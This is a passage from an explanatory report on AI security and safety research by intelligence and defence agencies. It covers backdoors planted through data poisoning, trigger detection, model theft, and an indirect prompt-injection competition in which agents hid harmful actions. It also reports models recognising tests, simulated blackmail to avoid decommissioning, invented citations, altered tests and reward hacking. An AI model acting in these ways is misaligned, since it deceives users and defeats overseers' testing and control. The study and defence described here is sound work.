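Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_t$ is the probability a language model assigns to token $t$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

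The trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Adding more clean text reduces the poisoned documents' share of the average error, but it doesn't teach the model anything that contradicts them. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

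The pattern held for other kinds of backdoor. The team took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a Llama model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. This backdoor is more worrying than one that produces gibberish, because the model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary safety test would have missed it.

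The figure of 250 may not apply directly to a frontier model. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion weights and go through more training afterwards, and in the German experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A subtler behaviour than gibberish might take more examples. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past junk filters, which can easily recognise gibberish.

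Still, anyone could publish 250 poisoned web pages, and people are unlikely to find them by checking samples. If the documents in the largest training set were similar in length, someone who read 1,000 at random would have roughly a 1 in 600 chance of seeing a poisoned one. CSE's preference for research on data quality therefore seems sensible, if the research covers rare, deliberate faults as well as common, careless ones.

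### Searching a finished model for a trigger

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI in February 2019 and began work in 2020. The programme aimed to find backdoors, which it calls "Trojans", in finished models, for organisations that don't have the training data. In 2022 IARPA extended the work to more kinds of model, and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. The official account is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

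TrojAI worked as a series of contests. Test teams, including one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prepared models with and without backdoors. Research teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and the testers ran these on models they had held back. NIST published the scores on a leaderboard. The models included image classifiers, text models and systems that learn by trial and error. The programme added large language models after Meta released its first Llama models in 2023. It did not cover methods for finding poisoned items in a dataset.

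Two approaches to detection stood out. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor leaves a trace too faint for this method to detect.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. In a common version for image classifiers, the examiner takes $n$ ordinary images $x_i$ and searches, for each possible answer $t$, for a small change that makes the model give that answer every time:

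$$\hat{\delta}_t=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first part is the average error when $t$ counts as the right answer, so it is low if the change $\delta$ makes the model label every image $t$. The second part penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Making a clean model label every photograph "cat" normally takes a large change. If a tiny change is enough for "cat" but not for any other label, the examiner has probably found a trigger. The method resembles the worst-case search that Mądry and colleagues used in training, except that a single change has to work on every image.

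Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as the models grew. But it takes a lot of computation. An image classifier with 1,000 categories needs 1,000 searches. A language model has no fixed list of answers to search through, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{25}$ possible five-token trigger phrases. An attacker can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

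The programme also found many triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut almost as if it were a backdoor. For someone who only wants a reliable model, it hardly matters whether a trigger was planted, and TrojAI's methods can help find and repair such flaws. But an intelligence agency may want to know whether a supplier has been sabotaging its models, and a detector's alarm, though good evidence of a weakness, is much poorer evidence of sabotage.

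Removing a backdoor without damaging the rest of the model is still unsolved. The methods the teams tried lowered the risk, but the model's owner could not be sure that no backdoor remained. Detectors designed for images also worked poorly on text and had to be substantially reworked for each new kind of model.

The people who ran TrojAI wrote much of this assessment, so their admissions of failure are more persuasive than their claim to have turned backdoors from a curiosity into a recognised threat. They also concede that outside researchers took part less than they had hoped. The programme ended before AI agents became common, so their pessimism about language models concerns simpler systems than those agencies are now adopting.

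### What a signature can prove

A model's supply chain includes the datasets, foundation models, software, hardware and contractors used to build it. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside material. Most organisations have to rely on somebody else's checks, which are usually passed along through digital signatures.

The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the file of weights and signs it with a secret key. The user computes the hash again and checks the signature. If an attacker has changed even one weight on the way, the hashes differ and the user can reject the file. A valid signature proves where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. But a developer who trained on poisoned data without noticing will sign the poisoned model, and that signature will also be valid.

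Provenance records, which show where each dataset and model came from, have the same limit, but they help an organisation trace the damage once poisoning is discovered. If somebody discovers in 2027 that a popular dataset was poisoned in 2025, an organisation with good records can find out in an afternoon which of its models are affected. Without those records, it may have to suspect every model it has.

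### Stealing the weights, or imitating them

A model with 13 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes, which still fits on one ordinary disk but is harder to send out of a building unnoticed. If the owner limits outgoing traffic from the machine that holds the weights to one megabyte a second, sending out the larger model would take 23 days. Such limits, encryption and a short list of people with access are standard network security. Signals agencies have decades of experience with network security, from both protecting data and stealing it, so they may have more to teach AI companies about theft than about poisoning.

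An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour without access to its file, by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. If a linear model has three weights, three queries are enough to recover them, because setting one input to 1 and the others to 0 reveals one weight at a time. A neural network has far too many weights for this, and they interact, so the attacker instead trains another model on its outputs. The copy is often weaker, but it may be close enough to the original to rehearse attacks on, as the hackers in the NSA's story did with their copy of the firewall.

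Owners can limit the number of questions, look for unusual patterns in them, and return answers without probabilities. These measures also inconvenience honest users, who may need the probabilities to judge how far to trust an answer.

### Instructions hidden in the reading matter

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers mark which is which and train the model to follow only the owner's instructions, but this doesn't always work. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in the material, and an agent that mistakes them for its owner's can use its tools to carry them out.

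The largest published test was a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, and sponsored by UK AISI and several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including staff of UK AISI and US CAISI, analysed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for US$40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation in 18 scenarios, wrote software in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in eight.

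Each scenario began with a harmless request from a user. The participant controlled one fixed passage in the material the agent read, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and not reveal it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails, and an instruction planted in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. An intelligence analyst who reads a summary instead of the documents could be misled in the same way.

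In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a separate judge scored the final answer from 0 to 10 for concealment. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to fool. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

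A rate of 0.5 per cent sounds reassuring until one considers how often an attacker can try. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5 per cent, reaching the same chance takes only about 28 attempts. The lower rate therefore gives the owner much more time to notice an attack, but neither model is safe against a persistent attacker without other defences. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

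Attempts aren't independent. Dziemian and colleagues report that a small group of skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, and these participants would probably need fewer tries than the formula predicts.

The conditions mostly favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation in advance, they knew which action they had to cause, and they saw how the agent responded before trying again. Outsiders rarely know this much about a company's agent, let alone an intelligence agency's. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a one-turn attack. That seems too strong, because an average that includes beginners' attempts can't be an upper bound on what an expert would achieve. The competition also didn't let attackers follow up over several exchanges.

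The ranking of the models is also rough. Participants chose which models to attack, although the organisers hid the names. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including the one with the worst score.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Gray Swan has continued the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists one round in late 2025 and five more by August 2026. Repeating the competition is useful because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, and developers can train against it without making their models safer from new attacks.

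Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and US CAISI received all the attacks. The public got the test software and 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. Restricting access this way is responsible, since most of the attacks can't be patched quickly. But it leaves two government bodies with thousands of working attacks on commercial products, and the disclosure procedures for software flaws may not apply to these attacks.

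### Can guardrails ever be enough?

Developers usually respond to planted instructions with guardrails, such as a filter that blocks suspicious text or a rule requiring the model to refuse certain requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. NIST, where Apostol Vassilev works, presents the article as a mathematical proof and as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

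The claim is plausible because a fixed set of rules covers only the codes its designers foresaw and similar ones, while attackers can keep inventing new codes. For example, if a filter recognises a forbidden request in English, Arabic and several well-known codes, an attacker can make up a new code, explain it to the model and write the request in it.

Any claim of this kind depends on what counts as a guardrail and as a message. A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so the claim has to be about systems that still do useful work. A real model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so the number of possible messages is finite, and a list of all the bad ones would be a finite set of guardrails. An impossibility result therefore needs either messages of unlimited length or a limit on how many rules the defender can have. Nobody could write the full list in practice,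 because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows $10^{50}$ messages of ten tokens.

Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't establish how long an attack takes to find. An operator has good reason to prefer a model that fails once in 200 attempts to one that fails once in 12, though both are imperfect. Developers therefore have reason to keep improving the filters even if perfection is impossible.

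The claim also leaves room for defences that don't depend on recognising bad text. An agent without access to a payment system can't make a payment, whatever it reads. Similarly, an agency could give an agent that summarises intercepts read-only access to one collection and no way to send messages. A planted instruction could still spoil the summary, which would be a serious problem, but it couldn't make the agent send secrets out or delete anything. However, every restriction makes the agent less useful, so there will always be pressure to relax the restrictions and trust the guardrails.

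### What the agencies advise

The agencies' joint guidance is mostly about limiting access and keeping track of components. In November 2023 the NSA, Britain's NCSC, CISA and other partners issued *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* for organisations that build, supply or run AI systems.

More specialised advice followed. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, was the first publication of the NSA's AI security centre. According to the NSA (2024), it advises owners of national security systems and defence companies that run AI built by others to validate a system before using it, protect the weights, restrict access and keep logs. The NSA (2025) announced *AI Data Security* in May of that year. It covers the data used to train and operate AI, and its recommendations include tracking where data comes from and using digital signatures to detect changes. In December 2025,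 American, Australian and other agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations.

This is sound advice against an intruder who alters a dataset or model file after its makers have finished it. It would do much less against 250 poisoned pages that were already on the web when the developer collected them, because their records and signatures would be valid. Guidance has to rely on measures that work today, and there are few for poisoning at the source.

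### The NSA's centre and its new name

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the Artificial Intelligence Security Center on 28 September 2023. He said the United States had an advantage in AI but could not take it for granted, according to the Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The centre became part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already worked with defence companies and foreign partners. The NSA says the centre's goal is to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other agencies. Most of its public output is guidance, as one would expect from an office whose findings are often classified.

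The NSA's website still listed the centre under its original name in March 2026, and the new name had appeared by November. The NSA doesn't seem to have explained the change, but the cause is almost certainly the White House's September order on terminology, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order specifically covers agencies' websites, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

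President Trump's stated objection was to the word "artificial". He had told the United Nations a week earlier that it makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times also interpreted the renaming as an attempt to improve the image of a technology that had become unpopular with voters.

There is no sign that the centre's work changed with its name. The Pentagon's AI office also became the Super Intelligence Office that autumn, and the department said its existing programmes would continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The order doesn't require agencies to change older documents, so the centre's guidance from 2024 and 2025 can keep the old name. Anyone looking for its work has to search for both names. The NSA's separate reorganisation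 could matter more to the centre. A source expected it to take full effect in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

### Britain's laboratory

The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) as a partnership at a NATO conference in November 2024, with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). That was roughly two and a half times the Canadian grant to Lie's group at the exchange rates of the time. Because the fund is cross-government, the amount isn't a measure of what GCHQ spends on AI security.

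The partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the foreign and technology ministries, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes. Plexal also lists the defence ministry's research laboratory and the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. The trade journalist Brian Sims reported that the government wanted industry to add funding and planned to look for foreign partners first among NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

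The partners have different jobs. At Oxford, five science departments took on an initial ten doctoral students, and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies AI supply chains and how well prepared countries are, according to the university's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. The Turing Institute runs research with other universities in Britain and close allies. Belfast works with companies on security products that use AI, and Plexal recruits businesses. A later LASR collaboration with GCHQ, the NCSC and Cisco, the American network equipment maker, is to run research and demonstration projects from north-west England.

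LASR's aims go beyond protecting AI. *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* says LASR's purpose is to detect, disrupt and deter threats "to and from AI", and includes commercial advantage and "dual-use" (civilian and military) tools. A doctoral student who joins to study how models fail may therefore find that partners want to use the findings in several ways. Unlike the Canadian grants, LASR does not appear from its public descriptions to require classified work as a condition of taking part.

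In 2026 LASR invited proposals on three subjects. Calls on the security of agents and of AI infrastructure ran from January to early March. A call on supply chains, particularly hidden risks in models trained by others, ran from March to July. This last call covers much the same problem that TrojAI left unsolved for language models.

LASR promotes its research findings on its front page but names no papers there. Two of its partners, the Turing Institute and UK AISI, helped write the poisoning study, but that doesn't show that LASR paid for it. The laboratory's first doctoral students are unlikely to have finished by 2026, so it would be unfair to judge it by its publications yet.

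### What the priorities leave out

Britain's technology ministry also commissioned Lancaster University to look for gaps in AI security research. The team used automated methods to find more than 9,100 sources in the peer-reviewed literature since 2020 and sort them by theme. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* lists five areas that need more work. Most of them match something that signals agencies or their partners already fund or recommend:

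| Gap found at Lancaster | Related work by agencies and partners |
|---|---|
| Ways to guarantee or verify that data is intact | CSE's preference for data-centred research; the 2025 guidance on data security |
| Security of the infrastructure under generative AI and agents | LASR's calls on infrastructure and on agents; the GPU attacks by Saileshwar's group |
| Users who rely on false or malicious output | Discussed in the NSA's journal, but not the subject of a CSE or LASR call |
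| Where outside models and data come from | LASR's supply-chain call; TrojAI |
| Safe disposal of old AI systems | Not the subject of a CSE or LASR call |

The ministry that commissioned the review is also a LASR partner, which makes the match between LASR's calls and the review less significant. Paper counts are also hard to interpret, since a subject may have few papers because it is neglected, because it is easy, or because researchers think it doesn't matter much. The counts leave out classified work and research that companies don't publish, which could be most of the work on model theft.

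Like CSE's call, LASR's three subjects seem to leave out how often users check an agent's work against the originals, and what would make them check more. This looks like a real omission, because agents in Gray Swan's competition hid what they had done from the people they were working for. When an agent does that, the last protection is the user's own habit of checking. Someone who opens the original e-mails now and then will eventually notice the missing deadline.

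Disposing of old models safely is an easier problem to fix. If a department fine-tunes a model on secret documents and then replaces it, the old weights may still contain extractable traces of those documents. Deleting the file from the server doesn't remove the backups, the compressed version on an analyst's laptop or the copy a contractor kept for testing.

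## Safety: models that misbehave without an attacker

Checking data, signing files and restricting access protect a model from other people. They don't help if ordinary training has produced a model that works towards something its operator didn't want. Researchers call such a model misaligned. A simple example is an agent that rewrites the tests it was supposed to pass. A misaligned model can still be robust, in that it behaves the same way when conditions change, and secure, in that nobody has tampered with it.

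### Two ways to learn the wrong goal

DARPA's guide to AI Forge calls many AI failures "failures of intent" and divides them into two kinds. One is goal misspecification, in which the score used in training doesn't capture what people actually want. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a robot arm that people trained by watching it through a camera and rewarding it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like it was grasping it.

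An agency could make the same mistake when it trains a model to write intelligence summaries. Suppose each citation earns one point, unless a checker finds that the source doesn't support the claim, which costs five points. If checkers have time for one citation in ten, an invented citation earns on average

$$0.9\times 1-0.1\times 5=0.4$$

A real citation earns a full point, but when the model can't find one, it scores higher by inventing one than by leaving the citation out. The trainers would have to check more than one citation in six to remove that advantage, and checking works only for inventions the checkers can spot.

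Goal misgeneralisation happens when the score is right but the training examples fit more than one goal. In the standard illustration, which CNAS also uses, experimenters train an agent to get through obstacle courses to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end. When they move the coin, the agent ignores it and still goes to the right-hand end.

For an intelligence example, suppose an agency trains a model to pick out messages about arms smuggling. In the training data, all of these messages come from one network, whose members use an app that nobody else in the data uses. Call the rule "flag smuggling" $g_1$ and the rule "flag this app" $g_2$. They give the same answer on every example, so their average errors are equal:

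$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(g_1(x_i),y_i\big)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(g_2(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Learning the right rule instead would not reduce the training error, and the app is probably easier to learn. The model would get a perfect score on a test that used more messages from the same collection. If the smugglers then change apps, the model will miss their messages and keep flagging whoever still uses the old one.

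DARPA defines goal misgeneralisation more loosely, as a learned capability that works in training and fails catastrophically in a new situation. That would also cover a translation model that fails on an unfamiliar dialect. The agent in the coin example hasn't lost any capability, since it still gets past the obstacles. An analyst can often tell when a model has lost a skill because its output is obvious nonsense, but the work of a model that skilfully pursues the wrong goal looks fine.

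### Who set AI Forge's agenda

AI Forge is the best public evidence that American defence and intelligence bodies have taken up these questions. DARPA launched it on 1 June 2026 with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and US CAISI. It funds university research on interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping systems acting as their operators intend) and adversarial robustness.

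The White House chose those three areas in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a programme on them and named DARPA to lead it. In January 2026, a workshop brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on the problems within each area, which became 15 research challenges. *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), by Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, lists no universities among the workshop's participants. Five months later, DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute.

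Beyond the workshop, the companies sit on a scientific advisory board and supply computing power and access to models. DARPA tells them that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. They know their models better than anyone, so leaving them out would be a mistake. But they are also helping to decide how the government will check products they hope to sell it, and a consensus among eight sellers and their customers is unlikely to cover whether a task should be given to AI at all.

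In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter to universities, Marge offered US$750,000 to US$3 million or more for projects of up to a year. The first cycle capped each project at US$1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page on the forum's website. That cap is somewhat more than Lie's group in Canada gets in a year. The work is unclassified, teams should release their results under open-source licences, and only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. In late August, 129 institutions were taking part but no project had begun, so AI Forge is evidence of what these bodies want to know but has produced no findings yet.

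### Finding what caused an answer

DARPA complains that many interpretability methods show only correlation. In the smuggling example, such a method might report that the model's internal numbers look different for messages sent through the app. The model may still make no use of that difference. To show that it does, somebody has to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes. A common way of doing this is called activation patching:

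1. Run the model on a smuggling message sent through the app, and note the probability that it flags the message, say 0.96.
2. Run it on the same message sent through another app, and save the internal numbers at one point in the network.
3. Run the original message again, but overwrite the numbers at that point with the saved ones.
4. Compare the probabilities.

If the probability falls to 0.10, the decision depends on information about the app stored at that point in the network. If it stays at 0.96, either the cause is elsewhere or the model also stores the same information in another place.

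Changing the app in the message would reveal the same dependence with less effort. Looking inside the model is worth the trouble only if the mechanism lets engineers predict answers to messages they haven't tried. DARPA is asking for methods that let operators predict how a mechanism will behave under stress, and it describes the academic work so far as promising proofs of concept. Researchers who have credits to query a company's model also don't necessarily get access to its internal numbers. Much of the causal work may therefore have to use models with published weights, and the findings may not carry over to the models agencies buy.

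DARPA also wants software that automatically explains a model's behaviour to different kinds of user, but it warns that this could produce fluent but false explanations that people trust too much. One safeguard is to treat each explanation as a prediction and test it. If the explanation is that the model flagged a message for mentioning rifles, an engineer can delete the mention of rifles and check whether the model still flags the message.

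### Tracing a failure through a long task

An agent might take 200 steps over several hours and then file an incorrect report. The cause could be a document it misread at step 40, a web page that changed halfway through, or a slow drift in which no single step looks bad. DARPA wants ways to find the cause without access to the model's internals, which agencies that rent commercial models usually lack.

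One way to find the step that caused an agent to fail is to restart the agent many times from saved points in the task, because the same model can act differently on each run. If it fails 10 per cent of the time when restarted just before step 40 and 70 per cent of the time when restarted just after, something at step 40 probably caused the failure. An investigator can find that step by halving the range each round, which takes about eight rounds for 200 steps. With 50 restarts a round, that is about 400 restarts, compared with 10,000 to test every step.

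The shortcut works only if the failure rate jumps at one point. If the agent drifts gradually, the rate rises over the whole task and no single step is responsible. The method also needs a copy of everything the agent read and did, because restarting from step 40 proves little if a web page it read has since changed. This makes DARPA's request for verifiable records of an agent's interactions useful. Without such records, the agency, the vendor and the data supplier can each blame the others for a failure.

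### Tests that a model can recognise

Another DARPA challenge starts from the claim that today's benchmarks don't credibly predict how agents perform in real use. One reason is that a capable agent may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of real tasks, recognises a share $r$ of tests as tests, and behaves well whenever it does. The misbehaviour that testers observe is then

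$$(1-r)\,m$$

Two models might each misbehave in 5 per cent of real tasks but behave well whenever they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 10 per cent of tests and the newer one recognises 80 per cent, testers will measure misbehaviour rates of 4.5 per cent and 1 per cent. The newer model will look more than four times as safe, although both misbehave equally often in real tasks.

The recognition rates in this example are close to real ones. According to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test in over 80 per cent of runs of some misalignment tests, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. The assumption that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test is too strong, because it may remark that a scenario looks artificial and then act as it would have done anyway. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated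 with recognising tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more. This causal experiment, of the kind DARPA wants, suggests that at least part of the model's good score came from recognising the test.

DARPA's remedies include tests that keep changing, sudden disruptions during a task, realistic simulated settings, and red-teaming for deception and drifting goals. Intelligence agencies have an advantage because they could build tests from real old intercepts, which should look less artificial than invented material. However, a model may know from its training data how the events in those intercepts turned out, and that could also help it recognize the test.

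Rare failures are a problem even if no model ever recognises a test. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ still compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks. DARPA asks for better ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes, because average performance is a poor guide to that risk.

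A related challenge is evaluating AI systems whose scientific work is too advanced for human experts to judge easily. DARPA expects AI to help judge this work, and it wants ways to check whether the AI judges are reliable. Intelligence assessments are similarly hard to judge, because the right answer may take years to emerge or may never emerge.

### The argument of *Off Target*

CNAS argues that misalignment will increasingly limit what national-security agencies can do with AI. Until recently, models weren't good enough for sensitive work, so agencies lost little by restricting them. As models improve, an agency gains more by giving them wider access to data, a link to command systems or an open internet connection, and its decision comes to depend on whether it can trust them.

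CNAS considers a misaligned model worse than a merely unreliable one for three reasons. Better capabilities can make it more dangerous, since a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will get better at finding them. It may look fine in testing, as the smuggling model would. And its errors are biased in the same direction, so they accumulate instead of partly cancelling as random errors do.

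The paper's most striking evidence is an Anthropic experiment from June 2025. Models from several developers read a simulated company's e-mails, which showed that the models were about to be decommissioned and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Leading models regularly blackmailed him. CNAS accepts that the scenario was contrived and that misbehaviour has so far been milder in real use, but argues that when a model fails in a contrived setting, its developer can promise less about how it will behave in ordinary ones.

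Its less dramatic evidence is more persuasive. In conversations chosen to resemble real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it hadn't, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests so its code appeared to pass, even when instructed not to. These are the failures an intelligence agency is most likely to encounter, and a busy analyst could easily miss them.

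CNAS attributes part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including cheating. Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task can go on to sabotage and deceive in others. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced this effect.

CNAS also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers planted backdoors in models, and the backdoors survived safety training. This supports the claim that safety training can miss a hidden fault, but it doesn't show how often such faults arise on their own. All of the models discussed date from 2025 or earlier. CNAS reports that later models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable and less prone to misbehave, so the problem doesn't simply grow with capability.

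The weakest step is the claim that misalignment may be more likely in national-security work. CNAS gives one convincing reason, which is that war and espionage produce situations that no training set contains, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Another reason is at least plausible. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas an agency needs a model that keeps secrets and sometimes deceives, but only when authorised. The suggestion that stories about military AI turning on its operators could make military models do so is much more speculative. It extrapolates from evidence that fiction in the training data can influence a model's behaviour. CNAS concedes that there has been little research on whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely. A fairly simple test would be to give a model the same tasks in military and civilian wording and compare the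 results.

Most of the paper's recommendations don't depend on this step, because a failure in a targeting or intelligence system does more harm even if it is no more likely. These recommendations include running tests that assume the model is working against its operators, and buying from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's. CNAS also warns agencies against rejecting a model just because its written reasoning reveals bad intentions, since that would reward developers who train the reasoning to look harmless without changing the behaviour. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds a lot of AI safety research, supported the paper, though CNAS says that it keeps sole editorial control.

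### How much signals agencies pay

Very little of the money for this research visibly comes from signals agencies. According to Marge, DARPA and NSF lead the council that manages AI Forge, provides its base funding and approves its projects. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including IARPA, US Cyber Command and "IC" (the intelligence community), but doesn't name the NSA. "IC" may include the NSA, and Cyber Command's head has long also been the NSA's director, but a sponsor may contribute problems and advice without providing money. In DARPA's launch announcement, an NSF official described the intelligence community's role as supplying "use cases".

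However, the five AI programmes that IARPA announced in April 2026 all use AI, and none is described as research on how AI goes wrong. They are meant to help design circuits, answer questions from commercial satellite data, interpret slang and coded language, work out where a video was filmed, and assess neurological conditions from video (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*). IARPA's programme on backdoors had finished by then. DARPA has meanwhile started another defence programme, CLARA, which combines machine learning with formal logical reasoning so that people can verify a system's conclusions (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

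In Canada, CSE pays half of the grant to Lie's group, but its call for proposals was more about robustness and security than about safety. Agencies may spend more in secret. American agencies will have to spend something on testing, which is different from funding research on why models fail. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the intelligence community to set standards for testing AI before buying it, including commercial models for classified use.

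### What the programmes leave out

AI Forge covers much more of the safety agenda than the Canadian and British programmes do:

| Subject | AI Forge, first cycle | CSE's 2023 call and Lie's project | LASR's 2026 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or poisoned data | Poisoning | Data quality | Hidden risks in outside models |
| Unintended goals | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Explaining a model's behaviour | Five of the 15 challenges | One aim of Lie's project | Not named |
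| Bias | Not named | Bias in datasets; fairness in Lie's project | Not named |
| Effects on society | Not named | Only help with regulation and audits | Not named |
| Loss of human control | Only an operator's control of its own systems | Not named | Not named |

Loss of human control usually means something larger than an operator's trouble with one system. CNAS identifies two ways it might become hard to reverse. A model could copy itself to outside computers, or it could help build its successors and pass its faults on to them. AI Forge has moved closer to this problem. By November 2026 its second cycle had nine challenges, including one on controlling AI that does research on its own, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Jobs, elections and concentrations of power remain outside all three programmes. US CAISI's remit is also narrow. NIST's *Center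 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, says its evaluations of national security risks will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons.

There is a good case for this narrow focus. A grant of about a million dollars can fund progress on explaining why an agent failed at step 40, but hardly any on predicting AI's effect on employment. The agencies know a lot about hostile environments but have no particular expertise in social policy. Many people would also be uneasy if a surveillance agency paid for research on what counts as fair or how AI affects democracy, since the agency would have an obvious interest in the answers. Other bodies can do the research these agencies leave out, as UK AISI does with loss of control.

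But this division of labour fails when outsiders cannot see the system. A university researcher can study bias in a commercial chatbot, but not in a classified model that selects intercepted messages for analysts to read. Suppose such a model wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent messages in one dialect and 0.5 per cent in another. Innocent private messages in the first dialect are then four times as likely to be read by an analyst. The operator may never notice, because the model still finds the messages it should. Research on whether a model follows its operator's intent does not help much here, because the operator had no intention about dialects.

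The case against narrowness is stronger for bias. Bias is an error in the agency's own system, it affects people who can't complain because they don't know about it, and measuring it needs no new science. An agency that already has a linguist labelling random samples of traffic in each language could use the same labels to count each language's false alarms.

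## Who decides that a frontier model is dangerous

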